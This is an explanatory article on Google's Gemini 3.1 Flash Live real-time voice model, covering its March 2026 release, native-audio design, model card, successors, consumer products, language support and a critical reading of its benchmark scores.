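# Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Google's March 2026 model for real-time voice conversation

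## What Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is and what has replaced it

Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is an AI model for spoken conversation in real time. It takes in live speech, along with video, still images or text, and answers aloud. Google released it on 26 March 2026 for use in its consumer products Gemini Live and Search Live, and offered it to outside developers for building voice agents, such as a program that answers a shop's telephone. "Flash" is Google's name for the faster and cheaper models of a generation, and "Live" marks models for spoken conversation. Google has since released two successors, Gemini 3.8 Live in September 2026 and Gemini 4 Live on 2 December 2026. Both consumer products now use Gemini 4 Live.

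### The release of 26 March 2026

Google released the model to the public, companies and developers on the same day. The public got it in Gemini Live, the voice mode of the Gemini app, and in Search Live, where users can talk with Google Search and point their phone's camera at something. Companies got it in Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience, Google's customer-service product. Developers got it through the Live API, which lets a program exchange audio, video and text with the model over one open connection. A continuous conversation over that connection is called a session.

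Google labeled the developer version "preview", which it uses for models still on trial, rather than "general availability", which it uses for models it supports in production. Yet it was already offering the model to the public in more than 200 countries and territories.

Two company posts set out the case for it. Wu and Ding (2026), in *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, addressed the public and companies, and Fortin and Schaeff (2026), in *Build real-time conversational agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, addressed developers. Between them they claimed that:

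- the model replies faster and speaks more naturally than 2.5 Flash Native Audio, its predecessor;
- it is better at picking out the speaker from background sound such as traffic or a television;
- in Gemini Live, it can follow the thread of a conversation for twice as long;
- it triggers outside tools more reliably in the middle of a conversation, and so completes more tasks in noisy places;
- it keeps more closely to a developer's instructions, even when the caller goes off in an unexpected direction;
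- it hears pitch and pace better, and adjusts its answer when a user sounds frustrated or confused;
- it supports more than 90 languages.

Nearly all of these are comparisons with one older model, and the evidence for them is uneven. Google published benchmark scores relevant to tool use, reasoning about speech and following instructions through a long, interrupted conversation, but none for background noise. Fortin and Schaeff write that "every millisecond of latency" counts but give no latency figures. Neither post gives the lengths behind "twice as long", in minutes or tokens, for the old model or the new one. Wu and Ding add that Verizon, The Home Depot and LiveKit, which makes software for voice agents, gave positive feedback, but this is little more than a reason to try the model.

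The press mostly repeated Google's claims. Li's *Gemini Live gets its 'biggest upgrade yet' with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* listed them on launch day, including a promise of "fewer awkward pauses" in Gemini Live. Thurrott's *Google Releases Gemini 3.1 Flash Live for More Natural Language Interactions* misstated one as "over 200 languages, countries, and territories". The 200 refers only to the countries and territories where Google was opening Search Live that week, and the number of languages is 90.

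### Two ways to answer a spoken question

Google's developer page, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview* (2026), describes the model as "audio-to-audio". The more common term is "native audio model", which means that the model takes in sound and produces speech itself, without separate programs for transcription and speech synthesis. The older design, which uses those separate programs, is called a cascade.

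Suppose a customer phones a hardware shop to move a delivery from Thursday to Friday, with a television on in the room. A cascade handles the call like this:

1. A detector decides that the customer has stopped speaking. This step is voice activity detection.
2. A speech-recognition program turns the sound into a line of text, something like "can you move my delivery to Friday".
3. A text model reads that line together with the shop's instructions and the earlier part of the call, and writes a reply. If it needs the order details first, it makes a function call: it asks the shop's own program to run an operation, such as a database lookup, and to return the result.
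4. A speech-synthesis program reads the reply aloud.

Panaversity's *Gemini Live Fundamentals*, a course page for developers, shows the same chain, with four conversion steps. Each step adds to the time to first audio, the delay between the end of the customer's speech and the first sound of the reply. Engineers can reduce this delay by starting a later stage before the earlier one has finished, but the order of the stages stays the same.

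A native audio model removes the middle of the chain. The shop's program streams the sound of the call to the model as it arrives, and voice activity detection is still needed to decide when the customer has finished. The model then processes the sound as tokens, the units in which its input and output are counted and billed, alongside the shop's written instructions. It may reason briefly before it answers, and the developer controls how much with a setting called the thinking level. It makes a function call if it needs the order, then generates the reply as speech. AI Engineer (2026), in notes on a Google DeepMind engineer's conference talk that April, calls the result "full-duplex, sound-to-sound conversation". Full-duplex means that sound can travel in both directions at once, as on an ordinary phone line.

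The difference matters because a transcript leaves out how the words were said. "Friday's fine, I suppose" comes out as the same four words whether the customer is cheerful or about to cancel the order. A long hesitation before "Friday" is also lost, though it might be a good reason to check the date. Overlapping speech is a worse problem. If a weather presenter on the television says "Thursday" just as the customer says "Friday", the recognition program has to write down one word or both, and the text model can't check the audio. A native audio model receives the sound itself, but only testing can show whether it uses that sound well.

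Cascades have advantages too. The first is that everything passes through text, so the shop can read the text model's exact input and output, and can check the reply against its rules before anyone hears it. A native audio model can also supply a transcript, and the developer page mentions audio and transcript arriving together in one message. But the model doesn't generate its answer from that transcript, so when a call goes wrong, the transcript may not show why.

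The other advantage is that the parts are replaceable. A shop whose callers keep asking for obscure fittings can swap in a better recognition program and leave the rest alone. Google sells parts for this purpose. In August 2026 it released Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, a speech-recognition model that accepts a custom vocabulary of up to 1,000 terms, according to the changelog for the Gemini API, the service through which developers use Google's models. The model can also label who is speaking, which would help with the television, but the changelog lists that feature only for the version that works on finished recordings, and a phone call needs the live version. In September Google added a speech-synthesis model, Gemini 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS, and listed "real-time voice agent cascades" among its uses.

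That fits poorly with what Google had said earlier. Saboo and Akil (2025), writing for Google Cloud about the previous native audio model, described "a fundamental move away from rigid, multi-stage voice systems". Nine months later, the company was releasing new components for multi-stage voice systems. Android Authority's *Google rolls out Gemini 3.5 Transcribe to improve real-time dialogue* (2026) reported that the separate transcription model was also going into two consumer products, Gemini Live and Search Live. In late 2026, Google actively supports both designs, and a business that has to audit every call may reasonably prefer the older, multi-stage one.

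### What Google has disclosed about the model

The main technical source is the model card, a short document that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, publishes with each model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) lists audio, images, video and text as inputs, and audio and text as outputs. The model can take into account up to 128K tokens of a conversation at once (its context window) and can output up to 64K. The developer page gives the exact limits as 131,072 and 65,536 tokens.

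The model card says Gemini 3.1 Flash Live "is based on Gemini 3 Pro". This seems odd for a model with "Flash" in its name, because Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, was the large, expensive model of the family. The card does not explain what "based on" means. Google may have trained Gemini 3 Pro further, trained a smaller model to imitate it, or built a model that shares its design and training data but little else.

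The phrase does not imply the ability of a Pro model. Google DeepMind uses the same wording for other small, fast models, including the one in *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026), which it describes as cost-efficient and built for high-volume work. Google DeepMind (2026) used it again in August for the 3.5 transcription and translation models. In the safety section of the Flash Live card, Google DeepMind reports that its own assessments found the model less capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Flash Live is probably a smaller relative of Gemini 3 Pro, but that is a guess based on the name, the price class and the pattern of the other cards.

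For almost everything else, including architecture, training data, data processing, hardware, software, known limitations and risks, the card refers the reader to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). Gemini 3 Pro is a sparse mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training, to process each token. This allows a model to be very large without a proportional increase in the computation needed per token. Google trained it on its own chips, using text, code, images, video and audio, including speech. The data came from public datasets, crawled web pages, licensed material, users of Google products (subject to their settings) and synthetic data from other AI models.

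That description is of Gemini 3 Pro, which accepts audio but outputs only text. Neither model card explains how Google turned it, or something derived from it, into a model that speaks, including what recordings Google used or how it made the voices. The cards also don't give a parameter count for either model or explain why the context window shrank from 1 million tokens in Gemini 3 Pro to 128K in Gemini 3.1 Flash Live.

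The borrowed list of limitations has the same problem. It includes hallucinations (confident false statements) and occasional slowness or timeouts, but not misheard words, strong accents or two people talking at once, which someone running a phone line would worry about first. One item in the list of risks, "possible degradation in multi-turn conversations", does apply to voice, because a phone call is a multi-turn conversation.

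Both models have a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, fourteen months before Flash Live's release. This hardly matters for the hardware shop, since prices, stock and delivery slots have to come from the shop's own database anyway. It matters more for general questions, but the model could use Google Search for those.

### The models before and after it

Gemini 3.1 Flash Live was neither Google's first model for live conversation nor its first native audio model. The dates below come from Google's changelog, except the last, which is the date of Li and Crew's (2026) announcement, *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*.

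| Date | Model | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Live | Public preview for the Live API, with billing |
| 20 May 2025 | Two early 2.5 Flash models | First Live API models listed with native audio output |
| 23 September 2025 | 2.5 Flash Native Audio | Better function calling and handling of cut-off speech |
| 12 December 2025 | 2.5 Flash Native Audio, updated | Better handling of complex workflows |
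| 26 March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Preview |
| 15 September 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | General availability |
| 2 December 2026 | Gemini 4 Live | Preview for developers |

Google measured 3.1 Flash Live against the December 2025 version. Xu and Sainath write in *Improved Gemini audio models for powerful voice interactions* that the December version also first gave Search Live native audio. Search Live had therefore already moved away from cascades, and people who used it in spring 2026 were hearing an improved native audio model.

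*Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026) announced two models in September. 3.8 Live was the default for quick dialogue, while 3.8 Live Extended Thinking could do longer reasoning in the background as the conversation continued. Gemini 4 Live went back to a single model with an adjustable thinking level. Google's announcement, reproduced in Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes*, includes the kind of figure the March posts lacked, putting the new model's initial delay at 0.39 seconds, compared with more than a second for 3.8 Live.

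As of early December 2026, Gemini Live and Search Live run on Gemini 4 Live, though some Search Live users may have stayed on Gemini 3.8 for a while. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Live Now Uses Gemini 4*, reported on 2 December that the new model had already replaced Gemini 3.8 in Search Live, but Google said the same day that it "is rolling out in Search". The new on-screen visuals that accompany spoken answers are due over the following weeks.

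The newest model, Gemini 4 Live, is in preview and not yet available to business customers. The model Google supports in production is Gemini 3.8 Live, which is generally available and which the sample code in Google's *Live API capabilities guide* connects to. Google replaced Gemini 3.1 Flash Live less than six months after launching it, and the changelog has no general-availability entry for it.

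## Using the model in Gemini Live and Search Live

The public got access to Gemini 3.1 Flash Live through two similar-looking products, Gemini Live and Search Live. In both, the user taps a button marked Live, asks a question aloud and hears a spoken answer. The user can also turn on the phone's camera to ask about something in view. Gemini Live suits open-ended conversation, such as planning a trip or rehearsing for an interview. Search Live is part of AI Mode, the section of Google Search that answers questions in AI-written text, and it shows web links on screen alongside the spoken answer.

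Someone putting up a shelf could use Gemini Live to talk over where it should go. Search Live is the safer choice for finding out how much weight a particular wall plug holds, because it offers web pages where they can check the number.

### Starting, sharing the camera and interrupting

The table gives the main controls on an Android phone. The Gemini Live controls come from the October 2026 version of Google's *Talk naturally with Gemini Live*, and the Search Live controls come from the early March 2026 version of Google's *Have a real-time conversation with Live in Search*. The Search Live instructions are a few weeks older than the model, so some buttons may have moved.

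| Task | Gemini Live | Search Live |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Open the Gemini app and tap Live, or say "Hey Google, let's talk" | Open the Google app and tap Live below the search bar |
| Share the camera | Tap Camera | Tap Video, or start from Google Lens |
| Interrupt an answer | Start talking | Tap Wave |
| Turn off the microphone | Tap Mute or Hold | Tap Mute |
| Read the conversation afterwards | Tap End | Tap Transcript, or open AI Mode history |

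Gemini Live stops when it detects the user talking, which could be a nuisance in a noisy room. The "Interrupt Live responses" setting turns this off, and the user can then interrupt by tapping the screen.

In Gemini Live, Mute turns off only the microphone, so the phone keeps sending video or the contents of its screen. Hold also turns off the camera until the user resumes, and it ends screen sharing altogether. Screen sharing covers the full display, which would include any private message that arrives. In both Gemini Live and Search Live, the camera turns off when the user leaves the app or locks the phone, and the user has to turn it back on manually.

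Conversations in Gemini Live and Search Live can continue with the phone locked, if the user has turned on the right notifications and settings. Search Live shows its links on the screen, so someone listening with the phone in a pocket hears the answer without seeing where it came from.

Google saves the transcript of a Search Live conversation in AI Mode history as a thread, which the user can reread and continue by typing. To return to earlier searches, the user needs Google's Web & App Activity setting on. Deleting a thread removes it from that history, though it can remain in the account's activity record for up to 24 hours. In Gemini Live, the transcript appears in the ordinary chat when the conversation ends, and the user can continue by typing or tap Live to speak again. Gemini Live also offers captions during the conversation.

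Gemini Live can also act in other apps, for example by adding an event to a calendar. Google's October list of connected apps and services has 27 entries, including Spotify, YouTube and several phone makers' own calendar and notes apps. People signed in with a work or school account can use only Google Calendar, Keep and Tasks. A user can undo an action while Gemini Live is open on the screen, but not while it runs in the background, so it's worth having it open before asking it to move a meeting.

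### From a US test to more than 200 countries

Ma (2025) announced the first public test of Search Live on 18 June 2025. The test was voice-only and open to people in the US who had joined the AI Mode experiment in Labs, where Google lets users try unfinished features. Search Live ran on a custom version of Gemini and used "query fan-out", Google's term for running several related searches for one question to find a wider range of pages.

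Google announced a version of Search Live with video on 29 July, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. On 24 September it opened Search Live, with camera input, to US users in English, without requiring them to join Labs. Google's *5 ways to get real-time help by going Live with Search* suggested pointing the camera at a home theater system to ask which cable goes where, or at "elephant toothpaste", a school experiment that shoots foam out of a bottle.

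Search Live is probably more useful for the cables than for the foam. The Live API accepts video at one frame per second, and Google warns in the specifications for Firebase, its app-building platform, that this makes it unsuitable for fast-changing scenes. If Search Live samples video at the same rate, it would capture only a few still images of the foam.

Search Live came to India next, in October 2025, in English and Hindi. Google's *Supercharging Search for India* said the company chose India because Indians were its largest group of users for both voice and visual search. 9to5Google's *Google updating Search Live with Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio* reported that US users moved to 2.5 Flash Native Audio in December and could then ask for slower speech.

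In early March 2026, Search Live was still available only to adults in those two countries, in those two languages. On 26 March, Google extended it to every language and location where AI Mode was available, covering more than 200 countries and territories (*Search Live is expanding globally*). In Canada, it became available in English and French. In India, Google added nine languages: Bengali, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu (*Search Live comes to more Indian languages*, 2026).

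Google credited Search Live's expansion to Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which it called "inherently multilingual". This overstates the model's role, because Search Live can only reach countries where AI Mode is available. AI Mode had already passed 200 countries and territories in October 2025, according to PPC Land.

Google had already made some progress on multilingual voice conversation before Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. In October 2024, The Decoder reported that Gemini Live would soon support more than 40 languages, with up to two on one device. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API*, Google Cloud claimed that the new model's predecessor could switch between languages without any setup. That model may have been too weak outside English and Hindi for a worldwide search product, but Google didn't explain in its announcement of the expansion what had been missing.

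### How many languages, and how well

The launch claim of more than 90 languages refers to the model. 9to5Google's *Search Live rolling out globally* applied the figure to Search Live, but that product is available in the languages AI Mode supports. By PPC Land's dates, AI Mode added five languages to English in September 2025 and more than 35 in October, for a total of at least 42. Google seems to have added more by March, including Gujarati and Odia, which were not among the Indian languages it announced for AI Mode in October. Google gave no total when it expanded Search Live.

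Google's documents give different numbers of supported languages for the model itself. In October 2026, Google's Live API capabilities guide listed 99, but Chinese and Portuguese each appeared twice, so the real count was 97, the same as the figure for Gemini 3.8 Live. The guide had one list for the whole Live API and by then already described 3.1 Flash Live as a "legacy" model, so the list doesn't show exactly which languages 3.1 supported in March, though it is consistent with "more than 90".

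In August 2026, when 3.1 Flash Live was still Google's newest general conversation model for developers, Google's Firebase specifications listed only 24 language entries for the same Live API. English appeared twice, for the US and India, which left 23 languages. Chinese, Swedish and Greek were missing, so a developer who checked only the Firebase page would have concluded that the model couldn't speak them. Most likely, Google forgot to update an old list. The entries look like settings for an earlier system, because each language comes with a region, such as Egyptian Arabic or US Spanish.

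The longer list has two entries for Chinese, Simplified and Traditional, which are writing systems. For a voice model, it would be more useful to distinguish Mandarin from Cantonese, which sound very different. The list mentions neither, so a Cantonese speaker can't tell from it whether the model will understand Cantonese. Arabic has a single entry, though its spoken varieties differ a great deal. Google may have taken the list from a text product.

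"Supports" also covers several abilities that don't have to go together:

- **Understanding a language.** The model has to follow ordinary speech, including regional accents, names and slang.
- **Speaking it.** The model has to pronounce the reply well enough that a native speaker can listen comfortably. Google's 30 preset voices for the Live API carry labels such as "Bright" and "Gravelly", with no indication of which languages each one speaks well.
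- **Switching in mid-conversation.** The model has to notice the change and answer in the right language.

Google doesn't distinguish between the first two in its lists. The guide is clearer about switching. Native audio models choose the language automatically, and developers can't set it with a language code. This is convenient for a family that mixes Hindi and English, because nobody has to open a menu. But the model could misidentify the language of a short reply such as "no", which is a word in English, Spanish and Italian. Google Cloud's page on the predecessor recommended giving language hints for more accurate transcripts, so automatic detection was evidently imperfect in that model.

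According to Google's *Change Gemini's language*, a user can speak to Gemini Live in any supported language, whatever the display language of the Gemini app. The display language does affect the "Hey Google" command, so someone whose phone is in English may have to start in English and then switch to Tamil. Some languages don't offer a choice of voice, and in October 2026 Gemini Live could draw on a user's past chats only in English in the US.

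Google described the model's quality in general terms but, as PPC Land pointed out at the launch, published no benchmarks or accuracy comparisons across languages. PPC Land suggested that a model trained in many languages should handle idioms and regional phrasing better than one that translates through English. This is plausible, but training data is far scarcer for Faroese or Wolof than for English, and a model can learn all of them together and still be much worse at some. Google's list of 99 languages includes both Faroese and Wolof and doesn't distinguish them from French. For anyone who depends on a less common language, some long conversations with the accents and place names that will come up in practice would be a good test before relying on the model.

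### What reviewers found

The launch coverage contains more opinion than testing. Android Central's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is a massive boon* welcomed the focus on listening because its writer finds it miserable to have to repeat things to a computer. The writer had expected Google to work on the camera and screen sharing instead. The article repeats Google's claims about noise, speed and following a conversation for twice as long, but describes no tests of them.

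In the June article *I barely use Gemini's default chatbot after trying the new Gemini Live*, Snyder (2026) found Gemini Live "finally useful for everyday queries" and preferred it to typing. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live had been in the product for almost three months by then, but Google had also just overhauled the app. In April, it had begun testing a Gemini Live without the old full-screen display (Android Authority, 2026). Snyder praised the new interface as much as the conversation, and one person's change of habit doesn't show which of the two made the difference.

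In August, TechRadar's *Google just fixed one of the most annoying things* called Gemini Live one of the best things about using Gemini on a phone. The annoying thing was how Gemini Live handled interruptions, which TechRadar evidently still thought needed fixing five months after 3.1 Flash Live came out. The article also complained that Gemini Live couldn't use other tools. This seems inconsistent with Google's October list of 27 connected apps and services, but Google was releasing them gradually, so the reviewer may not have had them yet.

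None of this measures whether the answers were right. For Search Live, the main questions are how often the spoken answer was correct and how often the linked pages supported it. Google's posts on the March expansion give no figures for either. The benchmarks for which Wu and Ding published scores don't test how well the model finds a good source. Google's help page for Search Live carries the usual warning that AI responses may include mistakes.

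Such mistakes are harder to catch in speech than in text with links beside the claims, because a listener has to remember the claim, look at the phone and find the right page while the voice keeps talking. When a wrong number could hurt someone, such as the weight a shelf can hold, it makes sense to stop the conversation and open the page.

A person can point the camera at a storefront and get information about the business without visiting its website. PPC Land advises local businesses to keep their Google Business Profile complete, because that data can feed into the answer. If the profile lists the wrong closing time, customers could hear it stated as fact.

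### What the later models changed

It is unclear when Gemini 3.1 Flash Live left Gemini Live. TechRadar reported on 26 August 2026 that Google was replacing it with Gemini 3.5 Live, which would handle interruptions, live visuals and mixed languages better. Google DeepMind's model card from the same day, *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), lists no 3.5 conversation model in its title. Android Authority reported that the model being added to Gemini Live that day was 3.5 Transcribe, the speech-recognition model. TechRadar may well have mistaken 3.5 Transcribe for a new conversation model, in which case 3.1 Flash Live remained in use until the middle of September. A few days later, some Gemini Live users began to see an option for live translation between two languages.

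Gemini Live and Search Live clearly moved away from Gemini 3.1 Flash Live on 15 September. Li (2026) reported in *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep* that Gemini Live had received the Extended Thinking version of Gemini 3.8 Live. Search Live also moved to Gemini 3.8.

Gemini 4 Live shortened the wait for the first sound. It also brought the Gemini app new voices with local accents from the US, the UK, India, Indonesia, South Korea and Brazil, according to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live, cutting voice response times* (McNeal, 2026). These voices change how the model speaks and aren't evidence that it understands people with those accents any better. They do suggest that Google thought its existing voices could sound better outside a few markets. The model is also going into Samsung's smart glasses.

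Search Live is getting the larger change. While the voice answers, the screen will show text and visuals made for that question. Schwartz quotes Google's examples of product comparisons, local results and step-by-step instructions. The person with the shelf could get a list of steps to check while working, instead of the spoken explanation and links that 3.1 Flash Live gave. Google says users will still be able to explore web links during the conversation. The visuals won't help people who listen with their phone locked.

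## Reading the benchmark scores

Google published three benchmark scores with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, all for the high thinking level. At the minimal level, which gives the fastest replies, the model's score drops to 70.5% on Big Bench Audio and 26.8% on Audio MultiChallenge. The scores below come from Google DeepMind's model card.

| Benchmark | Task | 3.1 Flash Live | Predecessor (December 2025) | Best rival on Google's chart | Who ran it |
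|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComplexFuncBench Audio | Handle a travel request through a series of function calls | 90.8% | 71.5% | None shown | Google |
| Big Bench Audio | Answer a spoken logic puzzle | 95.9% | 90.7% | Step-Audio R1.1, 97.0% | Artificial Analysis |
| Audio MultiChallenge | Give the next reply in a recorded conversation | 36.1% | 21.5% | GPT-Realtime 1.5, 34.7% | Scale AI |

### ComplexFuncBench Audio

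*ComplexFuncBench* (Zhong, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original test, which was for text models. It has 1,000 requests that a model can fulfil only by calling several functions in the right order. The 43 functions come from the travel site Booking.com and cover hotels, flights, car rental, attractions and taxis. To find a hotel in New York, for example, the model has to look up the site's ID for the city, then search for hotels with that ID and the traveler's dates. The average request takes five calls.

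A program checks each call against the correct one. A call passes if it is identical, if it returns the same result, or if OpenAI's GPT-4o judges that it means the same thing, so "NY" counts as "New York". After a wrong call, the model gets an error message and can try again.

Google converted the written requests into synthetic speech and ran the test itself through the Live API. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 90.8%, compared with 71.5% for the December 2025 version of 2.5 Flash Native Audio and 66.0% for the September 2025 version. The error rate fell from 28.5% to 9.2% in one generation. Google gave all three the same test, so the scores are decent evidence that the new model calls functions better than the old one.

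Google's chart gives 90.8% as function-calling accuracy but doesn't specify whether that is the share of requests the model completed or the share of individual calls it got right. Zhong and colleagues use both measures, and the two can differ widely. On requests that mixed several kinds of booking, Claude 3.5 Haiku got 70% of its calls right but completed only 38% of the requests. If 90.8% is the share of correct calls, and mistakes fall at random, Gemini would complete about 62% of five-call requests (0.908 to the fifth power). Mistakes tend to cluster in practice, so the true figure would be higher, but probably still well below 90.8%.

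The chart also includes only Google models, so it can't help a developer choose between Google and OpenAI. Wu and Ding write that 3.1 Flash Live "leads" on this benchmark "compared to our previous model", which is a strange use of "leads" because the comparison includes no competitors.

Speech also plays a fairly small part in the test, since only the request is spoken. The functions return text, and most of the difficulty lies in reading it and passing the right pieces to the next function. The request is a complete sentence with the dates in it, read in a clean synthetic voice. The 90.8% is therefore very weak evidence of how the model would handle the hardware shop's customer asking "can you do Friday, or actually, when's the van next round my way?" over a poor phone line with the television on.

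### Big Bench Audio

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, released this benchmark in December 2024. It has 1,000 spoken questions, 250 from each of four puzzle sets in Big Bench Hard, an older text benchmark. In one set, the model has to work out whether a walk ends where it began: ten steps forward, turn around, four steps, six steps, turn around. In the others, it has to count items in a list, decide whether an argument is logically valid, or work out whether someone is telling the truth based on a chain of people vouching for or accusing each other.

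The questions use 23 synthetic voices. The tested model answers aloud. Another AI model then compares the answer with the official one, and delivery doesn't affect the score.

Google's documents describe Big Bench Audio incorrectly. The model card says that the benchmark pairs audio clips, "ranging from speech to natural sounds", with text questions, and measures five skills, including sound recognition and the identification of accents and languages. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), a longer sheet on the same scores, repeats this word for word. But Artificial Analysis made the benchmark and ran it for Google, and its *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes four kinds of logic puzzle, with no natural sounds. Google's own chart also labels the score "Speech Reasoning". Most likely, someone at Google pasted in the description of another benchmark.

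The wrong description makes the score look like evidence for claims Google makes elsewhere. Someone who read only the model card could reasonably conclude that 3.1 Flash Live scored 95.9% on a test involving background sounds and accents.

The score still helps show whether a native audio model reasons worse than a cascade. In Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024), GPT-4o answered 92% of the puzzles correctly in text but only 66% when it listened and spoke. A cascade built around the same model did almost as well as the text version. Fifteen months later, 3.1 Flash Live scored 95.9% from speech to speech. The accuracy gap between native audio and text has largely closed, at least on short, self-contained puzzles.

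At launch, only Step-Audio R1.1 (Realtime), from the Chinese company StepFun, scored higher. 3.1 Flash Live outscored xAI's Grok Voice Agent (92.9%), Google's previous model (90.7%), Amazon's Nova 2.0 Sonic (86.6%) and two OpenAI models, GPT-Realtime (83.3%) and GPT-Realtime 1.5 (81.1%). OpenAI's newer model scored lower than its older one, which is a hint that makers of voice models weren't all trying to improve at this kind of puzzle.

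The benchmark has since become too easy to separate the best models. In early December 2026, twelve models scored higher than 3.1 Flash Live on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, led by Ming-3.0-audio-flash at 99.8%. The score for 3.1 Flash Live has risen to 96.6%, probably because Artificial Analysis changed its grader in May to recognize correct answers in long-winded replies, rather than because the model improved.

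### Audio MultiChallenge

*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that uses recordings of real people. Scale AI, which created it, had 47 speakers record 452 English conversations of three to eight turns each. The speakers improvised and left in their hesitations, and Scale AI didn't clean up the recordings.

The conversations test four abilities:

- **Remembering details.** A user mentions a nut allergy and later asks for a dessert recipe. In a harder version, heavy rain is audible early on and the user later asks what to wear.
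- **Keeping to instructions.** The user sets a rule near the start, such as changing the format of the replies after a certain phrase.
- **Staying consistent.** The user questions something the model got right, and the model shouldn't give way without a reason.
- **Following spoken corrections.** The user says "Let's make it four yuccas, hmm no six", and the order should be for six.

The tested model receives the whole conversation up to the user's last turn and gives one reply. The user's turns are recordings, and the assistant's earlier turns are text. An AI grader then checks the text of the reply against a list of criteria, nearly four per conversation on average. The reply passes only if it meets all of them. The grader agreed with human judges 93% of the time.

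Gemini 3.1 Flash Live passed 36.1% of the 452 conversations and GPT-Realtime 1.5 passed 34.7%, a difference of about six conversations. The margin of error on each score is roughly four percentage points either way, so the two models were effectively tied, although Google wrote that its model "leads". Google's previous model passed 21.5%, and the improvement since then is far too big to be luck.

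Google's chart covers only models that reply in speech. In the original paper, Gemini 3 Pro listened to the same recordings, replied in text and had a pass rate of 54.65%. Flash Live is "based on" that model but scored a third lower. A developer who can tolerate a longer wait might do better by having a Pro model listen and reply in text, then using a speech-synthesis program to read the reply aloud.

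Wu and Ding describe the benchmark as a test of reasoning "amidst the interruptions and hesitations typical of real-world audio". The recordings contain hesitations and people talking over each other. But the tested model answers a single turn and then stops, so the benchmark doesn't test whether it can cope with a customer interrupting it mid-sentence.

### How one model can score both 95.9% and 36.1%

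Most of the difference between the two scores comes from how the benchmarks work. Three of the four puzzle types in Big Bench Audio have only two possible answers, so a model that guessed at random would get half of those right and score close to 40% overall. That is higher than 3.1 Flash Live's score on Audio MultiChallenge, where guessing would earn almost nothing because a reply has to meet several written criteria.

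The all-or-nothing grading also makes scores much lower. In Gosai and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking met 74.6% of the individual criteria but passed only 40.0% of the conversations. Google didn't publish the share of criteria that 3.1 Flash Live met, but based on models with similar pass rates, it was probably about 70%.

Scale AI had each speaker talk to an existing model, either GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro, until the model made a mistake. Every conversation in the benchmark therefore ends at a point where a good model failed. This is a sensible way to build a hard test, but a score of 36.1% doesn't imply failure in two out of three ordinary phone calls.

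The gap between the two scores reflects a real difference in ability. A logic puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, while a conversation requires the model to carry details forward, notice corrections and apply rules from several minutes earlier. The models that Gosai and colleagues tested got worse at staying consistent as the recordings grew longer, with pass rates falling from 33.3% on the shorter conversations to 20.0% on those with three to five minutes of user speech. For someone running a phone line, the 36.1% score is more relevant than the 95.9%.

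### What the customers said

Wu and Ding report that Verizon, LiveKit and The Home Depot praised the model's "improved, natural conversation" in their workflows. Google chose the companies and the wording. It didn't say what the workflows were, how many calls they covered or what the companies had used before.

LiveKit also has a commercial interest, since Fortin and Schaeff list it among the partners whose tools work with the Live API. The Home Depot could have provided the most useful evidence, because a chain of hardware stores gets calls about deliveries that a voice agent might handle. The share of calls completed without a human, before and after the switch to the model, would have been more informative than praise. The published statements show only that three companies tried the model and found it acceptable.

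A post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live — Great upgrade from 2.5*, is still one team's impression, but it is more informative because it gives the conditions and includes complaints. The team makes joespeaking, a voice conversation service that moved from the 2.5 model to 3.1. In sessions of 3 to 14 minutes with 8 to 25 turns, they report lower latency, more natural replies and an end to the occasional disconnections they had with 2.5. They also describe two behaviors that made the product worse for users.

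### Tests with a caller on the line

None of the three launch benchmarks has a caller who reacts to what the model says. Several 2026 benchmarks do, usually with a second AI model playing the customer.

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) adapts 278 existing customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. In one, a customer phones to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address. In each task, the agent has to follow the company's policy, call the right functions and leave the database in the one correct final state. The simulated caller can have a strong accent, cough, interrupt, or say "hold on" to someone else in the room, and there may be traffic or chatter in the background.

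OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 85% of these tasks in text. The paper's three voice systems, Google's 2.5 Flash Native Audio and one each from OpenAI and xAI, completed 31% to 51% with clear audio and 26% to 38% under realistic conditions. Ray and colleagues reviewed 91 of the failures and attributed 79% to 90% of them to the agent, so the simulated caller was at fault in some of the rest.

Artificial Analysis later ran its own version of τ-Voice on newer models. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 37.7% at high thinking, about the same as GPT-Realtime 1.5 (38.8%). Its score on ComplexFuncBench Audio was much higher, at 90.8%. Both tests involve chains of function calls, but in τ-Voice the model also has to get information from a caller, remember the policy and avoid changing anything it shouldn't.

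These scores are for τ-Voice 1.0. Sierra, which developed the benchmark, has since released version 2.0, and Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two versions are not comparable. For version 2.0, Artificial Analysis uses 50 tasks in each of the three fields, a stronger model to simulate the caller, and only two voices. It also discards and reruns any call in which the simulated caller contradicts its instructions. These changes could raise or lower a model's score even if the model is no better or worse.

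τ-Voice has a blind spot in version 1.0: the simulated caller reads the agent's transcript and never hears its voice. If the model's transcript has "Friday" but its speech comes out as "Thursday", the caller carries on as if nothing had happened.

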